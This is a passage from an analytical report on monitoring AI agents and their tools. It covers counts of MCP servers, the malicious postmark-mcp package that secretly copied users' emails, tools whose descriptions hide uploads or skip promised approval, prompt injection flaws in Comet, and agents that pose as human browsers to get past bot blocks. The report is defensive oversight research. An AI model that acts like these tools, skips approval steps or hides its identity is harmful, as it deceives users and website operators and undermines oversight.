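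Stein accepts that the method can't meaningfully classify what agents do with general-purpose tools, and expects tool counts to reveal less about particular industries if such tools keep spreading. One proposed remedy is to monitor public collections of "skills", which are written workflows for combining tools to do a specific job. A skill for paying suppliers, unlike a browser tool, would show what an agent is being used for. But firms can keep their skills private, and Stein warns that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents start writing their own tools as needed.

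## Cohere's larger count and the servers that directories miss

Stein's count of 177,000 tools drew only on GitHub and one registry. In May 2026, Cohere, a company that sells AI models to businesses, collected data on 696,291 tools on 123,069 MCP servers from seven public directories. Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) introduced this dataset as the Agentic Task Ecosystem.

Cohere copied the names and descriptions of the tools in each server's listing, and counted a server only once if several directories had republished it. It found fewer than six tools per server. Tang and colleagues found about twice as many per server in source code, and they note that directories rarely list the tools a server offers. Cohere's dataset therefore probably covers servers much better than it covers tools.

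### A stricter test for automation

For each tool, Cohere found the closest task in O\*NET and asked a language model whether the tool carries out that task. A tool failed if it only informed a person, or if it handled one step of a process that a person still coordinates. Only about 18,000 tools (2.6%) passed.

Stein's method, by contrast, gave nearly every tool an occupation. Suppose the closest task to `pay_invoice` were "check suppliers' invoices and arrange payment" (an invented example). Under Stein's rule, the tool would count as finance work. Under Cohere's, it probably wouldn't count as a match, because it pays invoices without checking them. Stein's rule is better for identifying which industries tools relate to, and Cohere's for judging whether one tool can take over a whole task.

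*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a looser rule to build test scenarios for agents. It pairs an O\*NET task with a Smithery server whenever the similarity between their embeddings is at least 0.5. One server can match many tasks under this rule, and a lower threshold would produce more matches even with no new tools.

Cohere's strict test is weak for monitoring because it evaluates each tool separately, while agents combine them. The bookkeeper's agent might read an invoice with one tool, compare it with the order using another and pay it with a third. All three tools could fail the test even though the agent completes the whole task.

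The wording of O\*NET tasks also affects the result. More than a thousand tools match the single task "Use computer software to generate new images", which is broad enough for one tool to perform, while dozens of tools each handle only part of "maintain configuration control".

Cohere grouped the unmatched tools and found 1,136 categories that describe work. In 693 of them, the tools do smaller pieces of work than the tasks O\*NET records, and in 411 they span several recorded tasks. Only 35 have no plausible counterpart in O\*NET, and most of those concern managing agents. These three counts add up to 1,139, so either some categories overlap or at least one count is slightly off. Most of the low match rate therefore seems to come from tools doing more or less than a single recorded task, so it isn't good evidence that agents do little recognisable work.

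Cohere found a correlation of 0.54 between the tools available for an occupation and earlier estimates of how much of its work language models could speed up, which suggests that the matches are not just noise. But both measures rely on the same O\*NET task statements, so a task that sounds easy to do in software could score highly on both.

Cohere also found no tools for 419 of 923 occupations. Companies can build tools without publishing them, so Cohere goes too far in concluding that for many of these occupations "no one is building anything yet". Cohere acknowledges that it misses unpublished tools and argues that 2.6% is therefore a minimum, since they can only add to the count. But 2.6% is a share, and adding tools can lower it. If companies had 300,000 private tools, the overall share would rise to 3.3% if 5% of them passed the test, but fall to 2.1% if only 1% did.

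### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

*MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 56,053 distinct servers from eight directories by December 2025. Cohere reports that its dataset contains 85% of them. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of animal populations, a method called capture-recapture.

To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. Later the biologist makes a second catch. If it contains a fifth of the marked fish, it probably contains about a fifth of all the fish. The formula is:

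N = n1 × n2 / m

Here N is the estimated population, n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of animals in both. For MCP servers, n1 is MCPZoo's 56,053, n2 is Cohere's 123,069, and m is 85% of 56,053, or about 47,645:

N = 56,053 × 123,069 / 47,645 ≈ 145,000

The two lists together contain about 131,500 servers, so the formula implies that both missed roughly 13,500 more.

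If the lists were independent random samples, the 95% margin of error would be only about 400 servers either way. Rounding the overlap to 85% adds more uncertainty than that, and the assumptions behind the formula matter far more than sampling error or rounding.

### The overlap figures don't fit

Cohere says its dataset has roughly 66,000 servers that MCPZoo lacks. If 47,645 of Cohere's 123,069 servers are also in MCPZoo, that figure should be about 75,400. Even if Cohere had found every server in MCPZoo, it would still have about 67,000 others, so 66,000 is impossible if each server in one dataset matches at most one in the other.

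Different rules for removing duplicates could explain Cohere's larger count. Wu and colleagues keep one server from each group with very similar code, including forks (copies of a project that other developers can change). Cohere only describes removing republished servers. If three developers copied an invoice server and published their own versions, Cohere might count four servers where MCPZoo has one.

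In that case, about 57,000 of Cohere's servers could correspond to 47,645 in MCPZoo, and both of Cohere's overlap figures could be right. But the formula would then mix two ways of counting servers. If copies were equally common in the rest of Cohere's dataset, applying MCPZoo's rule would reduce the dataset to about 103,000 servers, and the estimated total would fall to about 121,000.

Cohere doesn't explain the discrepancy, so it could also be a mistake. Cohere says it is releasing the dataset, which would let other researchers apply one rule to both lists and recalculate the overlap.

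### Why the estimate is probably too low

Capture-recapture assumes that being in one list doesn't make a server more likely to be in the other. Directories break this assumption by copying one another's entries. Suppose there are 1,000 servers and one directory lists 400 of them at random. If a second directory also found 400 at random, about 160 would be in both, and the formula would give the correct total of 1,000. Now suppose the second directory copied 200 entries from the first and found its other 200 at random among the remaining servers. The expected overlap would be 250, and the formula would give a total of only 640.

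Directories are more likely to pick up a popular server that developers link to than one that somebody uploaded to GitHub and never mentioned again. This also makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

The directories overlap heavily, although the sources can't show how much of the overlap comes from copying. Tang and colleagues found 368,754 valid listings in 17 directories but only 124,267 separate projects, an average of about three listings per project. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives two figures for the share of projects in more than one directory: 41.9% in the introduction and 32.3% in the results.

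Deleted servers could cause an error in the opposite direction, because Cohere collected its data five months after MCPZoo's December count. If developers had deleted 5% of MCPZoo's servers in between, Cohere's dataset would contain about 89% of the remaining servers, and the estimate would fall to about 138,000. Copying is probably the larger problem, but nobody has measured either effect for these two datasets.

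### Duplicate, abandoned and broken servers

Even an accurate count of public servers would include many that nobody can use. The studies below check for different problems, so their pass rates are not directly comparable. The third row comes from an expanded version of MCPZoo that Chen, An and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking MCP Security*.

| Study | Starting point | Check | Passed |
|---|---|---|---:|
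| Guo and colleagues | 16,950 server entries | Not a placeholder, an unchanged fork, a template or an abandoned project | 8,060 (48%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 56,053 distinct servers | Starts and responds to basic requests, such as listing its tools | 16,356 (29%) |
| Chen and colleagues | 64,611 distinct servers | Supports live testing, after automated repairs if necessary | Over 37,288 (58%) |
| Tang and colleagues | 414,733 listings | Has an accessible repository with working links and code | 368,754 (89%) |

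The jump from 29% to 58% in the MCPZoo rows doesn't show that servers became more reliable, because Chen and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose and fix faults until the servers ran, which an ordinary user might not manage. It's also unclear from their abstract whether the 37,288 working servers exclude duplicates. If they don't, the rate should be calculated from all 113,927 servers collected, which makes it 33%.

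In the random draw from one registry, just under half of the servers ran. If that rate applied to all 145,000 estimated public servers, about 71,000 would work. This figure is very rough, because a server can fail a test simply when the tester lacks a password or an account with the service behind it.

Guo and colleagues found that only 26% of the servers on MCP Market passed their filters, compared with 75% on Cursor Directory. They checked 500 entries by hand and found that the filters identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy. But they report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year. These can't have been MCP servers that developers abandoned a year earlier, because MCP was less than ten months old when the team finished collecting data in September 2025. The dates may be wrong, or the directories may have listed older software unrelated to MCP.

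A server can work even if its listing is invalid. Tang and colleagues could validate only 2,906 of 10,338 listings on Smithery because they required public source code, and some of Smithery's remote servers may work well without it. Only 57 of 15,049 listings on AgentForge, another directory, were valid, which is harder to excuse.

A simple count can also treat new versions as new servers. According to *MCP Registry Census*, a public dataset with daily updates, the public MCP registry held 84,241 version records on 28 August 2026 but only 25,423 distinct servers. One server had 1,175 versions. In a simple count, 74.6% of descriptions look like duplicates, but the figure falls to 3.6% when the census corrects for repeated versions.

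Whether a monitor should remove copies depends on the purpose of the count. Four copies of an invoice server add little to the range of things agents can do, so one entry is enough for a study of abilities. But a different developer controls each copy and could add harmful code to it, so a security agency would want all four in its list.

### Servers inside companies

If the bookkeeper's firm writes a server for its own accounts and never publishes it, the server can't appear in either Cohere's dataset or MCPZoo. Capture-recapture can estimate only how many servers the lists missed by chance, so the figure of 145,000 excludes private servers.

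Cohere's count includes servers that software vendors publish for business customers, but not those that companies build for themselves. Cohere thinks these private servers probably involve back-office processes, such as the bookkeeper's payments. That is plausible, since a firm has little reason to publish a tool that works only with its own records, but Cohere offers no measurements to support it.

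The best available clue about the servers that directories miss comes from configuration files, which list the servers an agent product should connect to. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) found 9,200 server entries in the configuration files of public software projects. They matched 5,975 of these to a list of 78,302 possible servers from directories, package repositories and code searches. The other 35% may include servers that developers built for their own use.

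However, 35% is not an estimate of private use. Some unmatched entries are probably public servers that the matching method failed to recognise, and Tounoussi and colleagues have not yet measured its accuracy. The files also come from public projects, and a bank's internal projects might rely on private servers far more often. A configuration entry shows only that someone set up a connection, not that an agent used it.

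API Evangelist's *The Model Context Protocol Standard* (2026), a commercial report, counts 3,060 providers with some kind of MCP artifact but only 672 that publish a server outsiders can reach. The other 2,388 could include companies with internal servers, but they could also include companies that have only documentation or an unfinished project, so the difference is a poor measure of private use.

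Researchers can also scan the internet for running servers instead of reading directories. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites Zhou and colleagues' scan of 7,973 deployed servers, most of which lacked OAuth, a standard form of access control. A scan can find a server that a company left open without listing it anywhere, but not one that runs on an employee's laptop or behind a company firewall, where the most sensitive tools ought to be.

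None of these sources compares how much agents use private and public servers. Private servers could be few but handle most of a company's tool calls, or the reverse. The maker of an agent product can find out more easily because its client connects to both kinds. If the product reports tool calls to its maker, the maker could publish the share that goes to servers not listed in any public directory, without naming the customers or their tools.

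## The postmark-mcp package and the limits of tool descriptions

Even a complete directory of MCP servers would contain only what publishers write about their tools. In September 2025 a developer added one line of code to an email package called postmark-mcp. The package then secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outside address, although the tools' names and listed inputs stayed the same.

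### What is known about the theft

Postmark delivers email for other businesses and had its own MCP server on GitHub. According to Koi, the security company that found the theft, the package's developer copied Postmark's code and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark says it was not involved and had not published its server on npm before the incident.

Version 1.0.0 of postmark-mcp appeared on 15 September, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*. The Hacker News (2025) and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, both identify 1.0.16 as the first malicious version, which The Hacker News dates to 17 September. Snyk lists version 1.0.18 on the same day and found the package gone from npm by 25 September. Snyk's introduction dates the malicious change to 25 September, but its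 timeline contradicts this.

Koi published striking figures about the impact, some of which it describes as guesses.

| Koi's claim | Basis | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 15 versions that earned users' trust | Version numbers | The harmless versions lasted about two days |
| 1,500 downloads a week | Download count | 1,643 downloads in total, over about ten days |
| About 300 organisations affected | A guess that 20% of weekly downloads were in active use | No published count of victims |
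| 3,000 to 15,000 emails copied a day | A guess of 10 to 50 emails per organisation | No published count of emails |

The number of victims could be far below 300. Some of the 1,643 downloads may have been of harmless versions, and automated systems probably made many of the rest. If the developer released all 19 versions from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18, and a hypothetical 50 mirrors and scanners fetched each one, they would account for 950 downloads. But removing the package from npm did not remove installed copies, so some may have kept leaking users' emails after 25 September.

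### What the agent and its user could see

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent had used version 1.0.18 to tell the printer that a payment was coming. In the code that Snyk published, the `sendEmail` tool takes eight inputs, including the recipient, subject and text, and none of them mentions a hidden copy. After sending an email, the tool reports success and repeats the intended recipient and subject, so the logs of the agent product and the model provider would have looked normal.

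Asking the bookkeeper to approve each email wouldn't have helped, because the request would have shown only the printer's address. Postmark's delivery records could reveal the extra recipient, and both Koi and Snyk told users to check their email logs.

The package had a second sending tool, for emails based on templates, and the published code does not secretly copy those emails. Koi's claim that the package copied every email is therefore too broad, at least for version 1.0.18.

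A count like Stein's would have treated the harmless and harmful versions as the same action tool, even if it classified every description correctly.

### What the official registry checks

The official MCP Registry opened as a preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a week before postmark-mcp appeared. The theft shows how little the registry's checks could have established. It isn't evidence that they failed, since none of the accounts mentions a listing there.

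To publish, a developer must log in with a GitHub account or prove control of a web domain. To prove control of a domain, the developer places a public key in its DNS records or in a file on its website, according to Model Context Protocol's guide to authentication. The server's name must include that account or domain. Model Context Protocol also requires npm packages to contain a name that matches the registry entry.

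The registry stores metadata about each server: its name and description, where to find it and how to run it. The code stays on npm or another repository, and the Model Context Protocol project relies on those repositories and on marketplaces to scan it. According to the security company Socket, a project spokesman said before the launch that the registry might add code scanning later.

These checks would have prevented the developer from listing the package under Postmark's domain. But the developer could have listed it under a personal GitHub account, and versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would both have passed. A careful user might have noticed that the publisher wasn't Postmark. According to Koi, though, the developer used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects, so checking the publisher might have reassured the user. A verified identity also gives no protection if a Postmark employee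 adds the harmful line or someone steals the company's publishing credentials.

The registry's maintainers remove malware when they learn of it, but they don't remove servers merely for having security flaws. Model Context Protocol tells users in its moderation policy to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

Impersonation has continued since. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records an npm package that took a name resembling an official database server's. During installation, the package sent information about the user's computer to an outside party. The harm didn't require an agent to call a tool, so even a perfect log of tool calls would have missed it.

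### Errors, omissions and deception

A vague description gives an agent too little information to predict what a tool will do. One real tool's description was "Process some data", although it only inserted two inputs into a fixed sentence. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites a study of 856 tools in which 97.1% of descriptions had at least one defect and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. These defects make tools harder to use, but they don't show that the code does anything unexpected.

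Other descriptions leave out something important or say something false. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool whose description said it converted PDF files locally, when it actually uploaded them to an outside service. Another tool's description said it would ask for the user's approval before placing an order on an exchange, but it placed the order without asking. An agent that relied on this description could spend money while expecting that a person would have a chance to refuse.

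A description can also become false after publication. Until 17 September, the inputs of `sendEmail` showed fairly accurately where an email would go. The developer then changed the code but not the description.

Deliberate deception is harder to establish, because it is rarely possible to tell from code what its author intended. A hidden upload might be theft or a usage report that the developer forgot to document. The evidence of intent is strong in postmark-mcp, because an email tool has no ordinary reason to copy customers' messages to a fixed outside address.

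### How often descriptions and code disagree

Li, Ma and colleagues examined 10,240 servers in *Don't believe everything you read* (2026). They used a language model to summarise the functions in each server's code and those described in its README and similar files, then measured how many of the code's functions had a close match in the documentation. In 1,393 servers (13.6%), the documentation covered less than 80% of the functions. One server for a financial trading service had undocumented functions for submitting and cancelling orders.

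Li and colleagues ignored promised features that the code lacked, and they report no manual check of their method's accuracy. They also compared the code with documentation that an agent may never receive. In the trading case, a person reading the README could miss the order functions, but a connected agent might see a tool with "submit order" in its name. Their method would probably have rated postmark-mcp highly, because a hidden recipient adds no separate function to the code.

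Shi and colleagues compared tools' code with the descriptions that agents do receive. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, their program collected the main function and the other project functions it called, up to three steps deep. They asked Claude in one prompt whether the description and code agreed, and in another whether they disagreed. If the answers conflicted, they used a third prompt to choose between them.

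They found mismatches in 1,907 tools (9.9%), and 35% of servers had at least one. False promises of functionality were the most common type, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects, the category that would include postmark-mcp's hidden copies, made up 24.8% of cases, or about 2.5% of all tools. This category also includes harmless clutter such as leftover files, so the 2.5% figure is not an estimate of how many tools are malicious.

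The 9.9% figure is probably too low. The researchers manually checked 200 tools the method had flagged and 200 it had passed. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the passed tools (2.5%) had mismatches. At that rate, the method would have missed about 380 of the 15,123 tools it passed. The corrected total would be about 2,200 mismatched tools, or 13% of tools with descriptions, and the method would catch about 83% of mismatches instead of the 97% the researchers measured on their balanced sample. This correction is rough because it relies on only five missed cases.

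The audit left out another 2,170 tools that had no description. In Snyk's copy of the code, `sendEmail` has notes on its inputs but no general description, so a similar audit might have skipped it.

### What each remedy would have caught

| Remedy | Effect on postmark-mcp | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | Protects users who stay on 1.0.15 or earlier | Users who first install a harmful version |
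| Signed releases | Could reveal that Postmark did not publish the package | Harmful updates from the rightful publisher |
| Code scanning | Can find the added recipient | Harmful code that resembles normal code |
| Isolation | Limits other damage but not the hidden copies | Abuse of access that the tool needs |
| Comparing actions with the description | Can reveal the extra recipient | Actions that the test does not trigger |

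A user who pins a package to one version also misses later security fixes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of servers' initial tools by the latest versions, so old versions can quickly become outdated. The user must also pin the exact package, because the version a server reports may be wrong. In Snyk's copy of postmark-mcp 1.0.18, the server reports its version to agent products as 1.0.0.

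A signature on a release shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Postmark had no npm release of its own, so users had no genuine signature there to compare. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no cryptographic check on tool definitions and that clients don't warn users when definitions change. A cryptographic check would expose a rewritten description, but postmark-mcp would have passed it because only the package's code changed.

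Koi, which sells a scanning product, says its system flagged version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp immediately. Koi gives no detection date, and the package may have stayed on npm for up to eight days after the change. Comparing the code with version 1.0.15 would have made the new line easy to find, whereas scanning a whole program can produce too many warnings. VirusTotal (2025) used an AI model to scan 17,845 projects that were probably MCP servers. It had to pause after a few hundred because the model reported so many problems, and it then narrowed the search to signs of malicious intent.

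Scanners also vary widely in what they catch. Shi and colleagues created 40 examples of tools that secretly sent data elsewhere. Bandit, a conventional code scanner, flagged 31 of them, while Snyk's Agent Scan flagged five. Of 197 confirmed mismatches of all types from real servers, Bandit flagged only 34 and Agent Scan flagged 50.

A firm can isolate a server by running it in a restricted environment that blocks access to private files and unexpected websites. This could have stopped the fake database server from sending data out during installation. But postmark-mcp needed access to Postmark to send email, and it made the hidden copies by adding a recipient to its normal requests. Snyk advised blocking the thief's domain on the firm's network, but that alone would not have stopped the copies, because Postmark's computers delivered the emails.

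A tester could have compared the tool's behaviour with its description by asking it to email one person and then inspecting the request it sent to Postmark, which would have contained two recipients. The tool's reply to the agent would not have shown the second recipient. The tester would also have needed to test `sendEmail` rather than the template tool, and to repeat the test after version 1.0.16 came out.

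Many servers are hard to test in this way. The postmark-mcp server would not start without working Postmark credentials. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, missing credentials stopped 13.3% of the sampled servers, and another 37.5% never started. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked changes in registry descriptions for 89 days but did not measure how often the live tools need retesting.

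### When the server runs on someone else's computer

The operator of a remote server can change its code without releasing a new package. A user can't pin the version, scan the code or isolate the machine it runs on. The registry keeps no history of tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive registry versions and could detect when a server's web address changed, but not when its behaviour changed at the same address.

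A monitor can still send test calls and compare the answers over time. *ProbeID* (2026) tried this with 59 tools. After at least 22 days, seven had changed even though the servers reported the same version numbers, and the check rejected only three of them. In a simulation of trusted servers turning malicious, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But it compares the answers that tools return, so it could miss a theft like postmark-mcp's, which leaves the answer unchanged.

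Remote servers also disappear, so tests on them cannot be repeated. *MCPEvol-Bench* found that the share of remote servers still valid fell from 72.7% in the first week of its study to 52.0% in the twelfth.

If the bookkeeper had used a remote version of postmark-mcp with the firm's own Postmark account, Postmark's records could still have shown the extra recipient. But the operator would already have received the full text in the tool call, so it could have saved a copy on its own computer without sending a second email. Neither the firm nor Postmark would have had a record of that copy, and an investigator would have needed access to the operator's systems to find it.

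## The 2025 AI Agent Index

A tool such as `pay_invoice` does nothing until an agent product calls it, and tool registries contain very little about those products. A monitor needs a catalogue of agents to find out who makes an agent, which models it uses and when it asks for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by researchers from Cambridge, MIT, Harvard, Stanford and other institutions, is one of the most detailed. It describes 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025.

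### From 95 candidates to 30 products

The researchers first asked chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to search the web for the most significant agents available, which produced 95 candidates. They then checked the list against three others, including a directory of more than 600 products, and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. This stage could still have missed an agent that few people had written about.

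Each candidate then had to pass three groups of rules.

| Group | Rules | How many a product must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Does most of its work independently; can make at least three tool calls toward a broad goal; can choose tools and change things outside the model; can handle vague instructions and new tasks | All four |
| Impact | At least 10,000 Google searches or 20,000 GitHub stars; a developer worth at least $1 billion; a developer that belongs to certain AI industry or transparency schemes | Any one |
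| Practicality | Open to the public; works with little set-up and no programming; can do general-purpose tasks | All three |

The impact rules favour large companies. Microsoft's market value alone would qualify an agent it released, even if nobody used it. A start-up worth $50 million would normally need a product that attracted thousands of searches or stars. Inclusion in the Index is therefore evidence that a product or its maker is prominent, but not that many people use the product.

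The practicality rules exclude many agents that a government might want to monitor. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have qualified because they were internal. GitHub Copilot was a candidate, but the index left it out because it only does coding. Claude Code qualified because it can use code to do other kinds of work. An agent sold only for paying suppliers would fail the same rule as Copilot, however many payments it made.

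Products released after 31 December 2025 are missing too. The website's *2025 Edition* page still listed the same 30 agents in late August 2026, and there is no sign of a 2026 edition. The researchers accept corrections, but parts of the entries were bound to become outdated. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry, for example, lists GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and GPT-4o as available models, with a note that OpenAI retires older ones.

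### How the researchers filled in 45 fields

The Index has 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total. They cover the product's name, website, maker, models, tools, autonomy and interaction with websites, among other things. Eight of the 45 concern safety.

Seven researchers filled in the fields using public documents, websites, demonstrations and papers. Each researcher handled the same categories of fields for every product, which helped keep the standards consistent. Where they could, they opened accounts to look at the products, but they did not test how the agents behaved.

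A second researcher reviewed every field, and the team resolved discrepancies in 37 of them (2.7%). This review is a weaker check than the blind labelling in Stein's study of tools.

The researchers emailed the companies on 12 December 2025 and invited corrections by 11 January. They report that 23% responded and that only 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. The AI Agent Index home page lists 30 products from 22 developers, so it isn't clear whether the researchers counted companies or products.

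A few facts in the AI Agent Index come only from the companies. For example, the *Zapier Agents* entry uses the label "company source" for the claim that these agents keep no memory between sessions. The researchers promised to keep the correspondence confidential, so readers can't check what Zapier said.

### Makers, models and approval steps

Companies incorporated in the United States make 21 of the products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, and Chinese companies make five. OpenAI has five entries, so these figures don't show how many companies each country has in the index.

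Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models. Most of the other products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a fault in one model family could affect many products at once. Because nine business platforms let customers choose among providers, a monitor can't tell from their entries which model handled a particular task.

Twenty products support MCP, including 12 of the 13 business platforms. After the researchers have written a product's entry, customers can still connect it to new servers, including private ones that no directory lists. The entry therefore can't list everything the agent can do.

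The researchers rated autonomy on a five-level scale. At level 1, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request. At level 4, the agent involves the user only when it meets an obstacle, and at level 5 the user can only observe.

| | Chat products | Browser agents | Business platforms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of products | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Typical autonomy | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | Levels 1–2 during design, 3–5 in use |
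| Safety fields with no public information | 42 of 96 (44%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |

These ranges are only a rough guide to individual products. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, is a chat product but operates at levels 2 to 4.

The agents also differ in when they ask for approval. Three agents that programmers run from the command line ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, such as editing files. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. If the bookkeeper used one of these four, the agent should ask before paying the printer, but it might copy the wrong bank details from an email without asking.

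Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four that can act without supervision have no documented way to do this: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the agent from use.

Nine products have a documented sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach, and nine have no documented guardrails of any kind. The paper reports that only four have an agent-specific system card (a developer's report on safety tests): ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere, it lists only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini as having one. The Claude Code entry cites part of the system card for a model, Opus 4.5, so the count of four may include products that share a system card with their model.

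### "None found", "none" and "not applicable"

The 2025 AI Agent Index uses three labels when a field has no ordinary answer. "None found" means the researchers found no public information. "None" means they confirmed that the item doesn't exist. "Not applicable" means the question doesn't fit the product.

The AI Agent Index's entry for Zapier Agents shows the difference between "none found" and "none". The sandboxing field is "none found" because Zapier could isolate its agents without publishing the details. The field for bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws, is "none" because the rules of Zapier's bounty programme specifically exclude this product. The parent company field for Claude Code is "not applicable" because Anthropic has no parent company.

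The three official labels in the AI Agent Index don't cover every case. In the entry for ChatGPT Agent, the field for compliance with existing standards reads "unsure, likely same as ChatGPT". A program that sorted fields by those labels could not classify this answer.

The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). That average understates how much is missing on the questions that matter for monitoring, because it includes fields such as the product's name, which are almost never blank. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 (56%) had no information. If those 135 are among the 227, only 92 of the other 1,110 fields (8%) were blank.

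The gaps also differ greatly between products. The researchers filled in all eight safety fields for Claude Code, but only one each for Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Large AI companies publish the most about safety, so a ranking based on completed fields would partly measure how much each company publishes.

Reducing these labels to yes or no can produce large errors. The researchers documented outside testing for three products and found no information for 23. A monitor who recorded "none found" as "no" would report that outsiders had tested 10% of the products. If outsiders had tested all 23 without publishing anything, the true figure would be at least 87%.

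Even the count of three looks too low. The paper names Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, but according to the ChatGPT Agent entry, the company SecureBio tested that product for biological risks.

Some summaries of the findings blur the same distinction. The paper's introduction states that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, based on 21 of the 30 having no documented default, but some of those may still disclose it. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which assumes that they have such evidence.

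Missing information can make a product look safer than it is. The Index records known incidents or security concerns for eight products, and Claude Code's entry includes the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. A less popular product may have no recorded incidents because few researchers have examined it.

### The test of Comet that nobody had published

The AI Agent Index lists "none found" for third-party testing of Perplexity's Comet. The security company Trail of Bits had tested Comet before its launch, but published its account of the work, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, on 20 February 2026, seven weeks after the Index's cutoff.

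The researchers' label was correct because it described only what they could find. Anyone who took it to mean that no outsider had tested Comet would have been wrong. Perplexity could have corrected the draft, but the correspondence is confidential, so we can't tell whether it replied.

A completed field would not have shown that Comet was safe either. Security researchers reported several prompt injection flaws in Comet during 2025 that could let instructions hidden in content such as a web page redirect the agent. To judge the product, a monitor would need to know what Trail of Bits tested, what it found and whether Perplexity fixed the problems in the version people now use.

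### One entry for thousands of possible agents

ChatGPT Agent is a fairly uniform product. OpenAI makes the model and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent runs. The user must take part in certain steps, such as online checkout, and can stop the agent or take control at any time. Business customers can connect their own MCP servers, which changes what the agent can do, but the entry's description of approval steps probably applies to most users.

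HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relationships, lets each customer set up its own agents through Breeze. HubSpot's *Spotlight product deep dive* advertises more than 20 ready-made agents and assistants and a studio for building more. The Index covers Breeze in a single entry that focuses on what customers can build.

HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. One firm could create an agent that suggests corrections to customer records and has a salesperson approve each change. Another could create an agent that starts whenever a record changes and makes corrections without approval.

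The researchers rated the most capable agent that a customer could easily set up on each platform, so the Breeze entry, which goes up to level 5, fits the second firm much better than the first. The entry doesn't show how many customers resemble either firm.

For the same reason, the entry can't fully describe safeguards. The main limits on Breeze agents are the tools and staff roles that each customer allows. According to the AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents* entry, guardrails "can be added" to agents on Glean, another business platform. These guardrails protect only the customers who switch them on.

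HubSpot reported that an outside firm, PacketLabs, had tested Breeze by trying to break into it, but published neither the methods nor the results. Publishing them would help answer some questions, but a monitor would still need each customer's settings to know what that customer's agents could do. The same is true of all 13 business platforms in the Index.

### How agents identify themselves to websites

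When an agent opens a web page, its request normally includes a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser or program. Anyone can copy this text, so some developers also publish the IP addresses their agents use, which lets websites check whether a request came from the named agent.

According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, seven of the 30 products publish stable user-agent strings and address ranges. Six products explicitly use strings like those of Google's Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so they resemble ordinary visitors. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests.

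An agent can resemble a person without anyone intending to deceive. For example, an agent that runs in the user's own browser will ordinarily have the user's IP address. Browser Use, however, advertises that its agent can bypass systems for blocking bots and browse "like a human".

A signature gives a website much stronger evidence than a name. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key at a fixed web address.
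2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to calculate a signature from certain parts of the request.
3. The website uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if somebody used a different key or altered a signed part.

Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent as verified and gives the address of its public keys. Cloudflare handles traffic for many websites, so its customers may not need to build their own way to verify the agent.

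The programmer Simon Willison recorded a request from ChatGPT Agent in August 2025. Its user-agent string identified the visitor as Chrome, and only the additional signature fields showed that it came from the agent.

The signature in Willison's example was valid for one hour and covered the website's name, the type of request, the page's path and the address identifying the signer. It did not cover the body of the request, where a payment form would typically put the payee and the amount. A bank that kept such a signature could show that ChatGPT Agent had contacted its payment page, but the signature alone wouldn't prove that the agent had asked to send £1,840 to the printer. It also wouldn't show which user was responsible or whether they had approved the payment. It could, however, help a monitor link the bank's record to OpenAI's.

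A name published without addresses or signatures is even weaker evidence of who is visiting a website. Anthropic publishes names for Claude's web traffic but no fixed address ranges, so a website can count the visitors that use those names but can't use an address list to detect an impostor.

These figures describe what developers document, because the researchers did not test how the agents identified themselves. A developer can publish an identifier without always using it. For example, Perplexity publishes user-agent strings, but Cloudflare reported that some of Perplexity's crawlers used generic identities to avoid blocks.

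The Index counts one product that signs its requests, but this count may also be out of date. Botcrawl's *ChatGPT Work Cloud Browser*, a page in a third-party directory of bots, describes another OpenAI browser that signs its requests but has no entry in the Index.

### Other catalogues of agents

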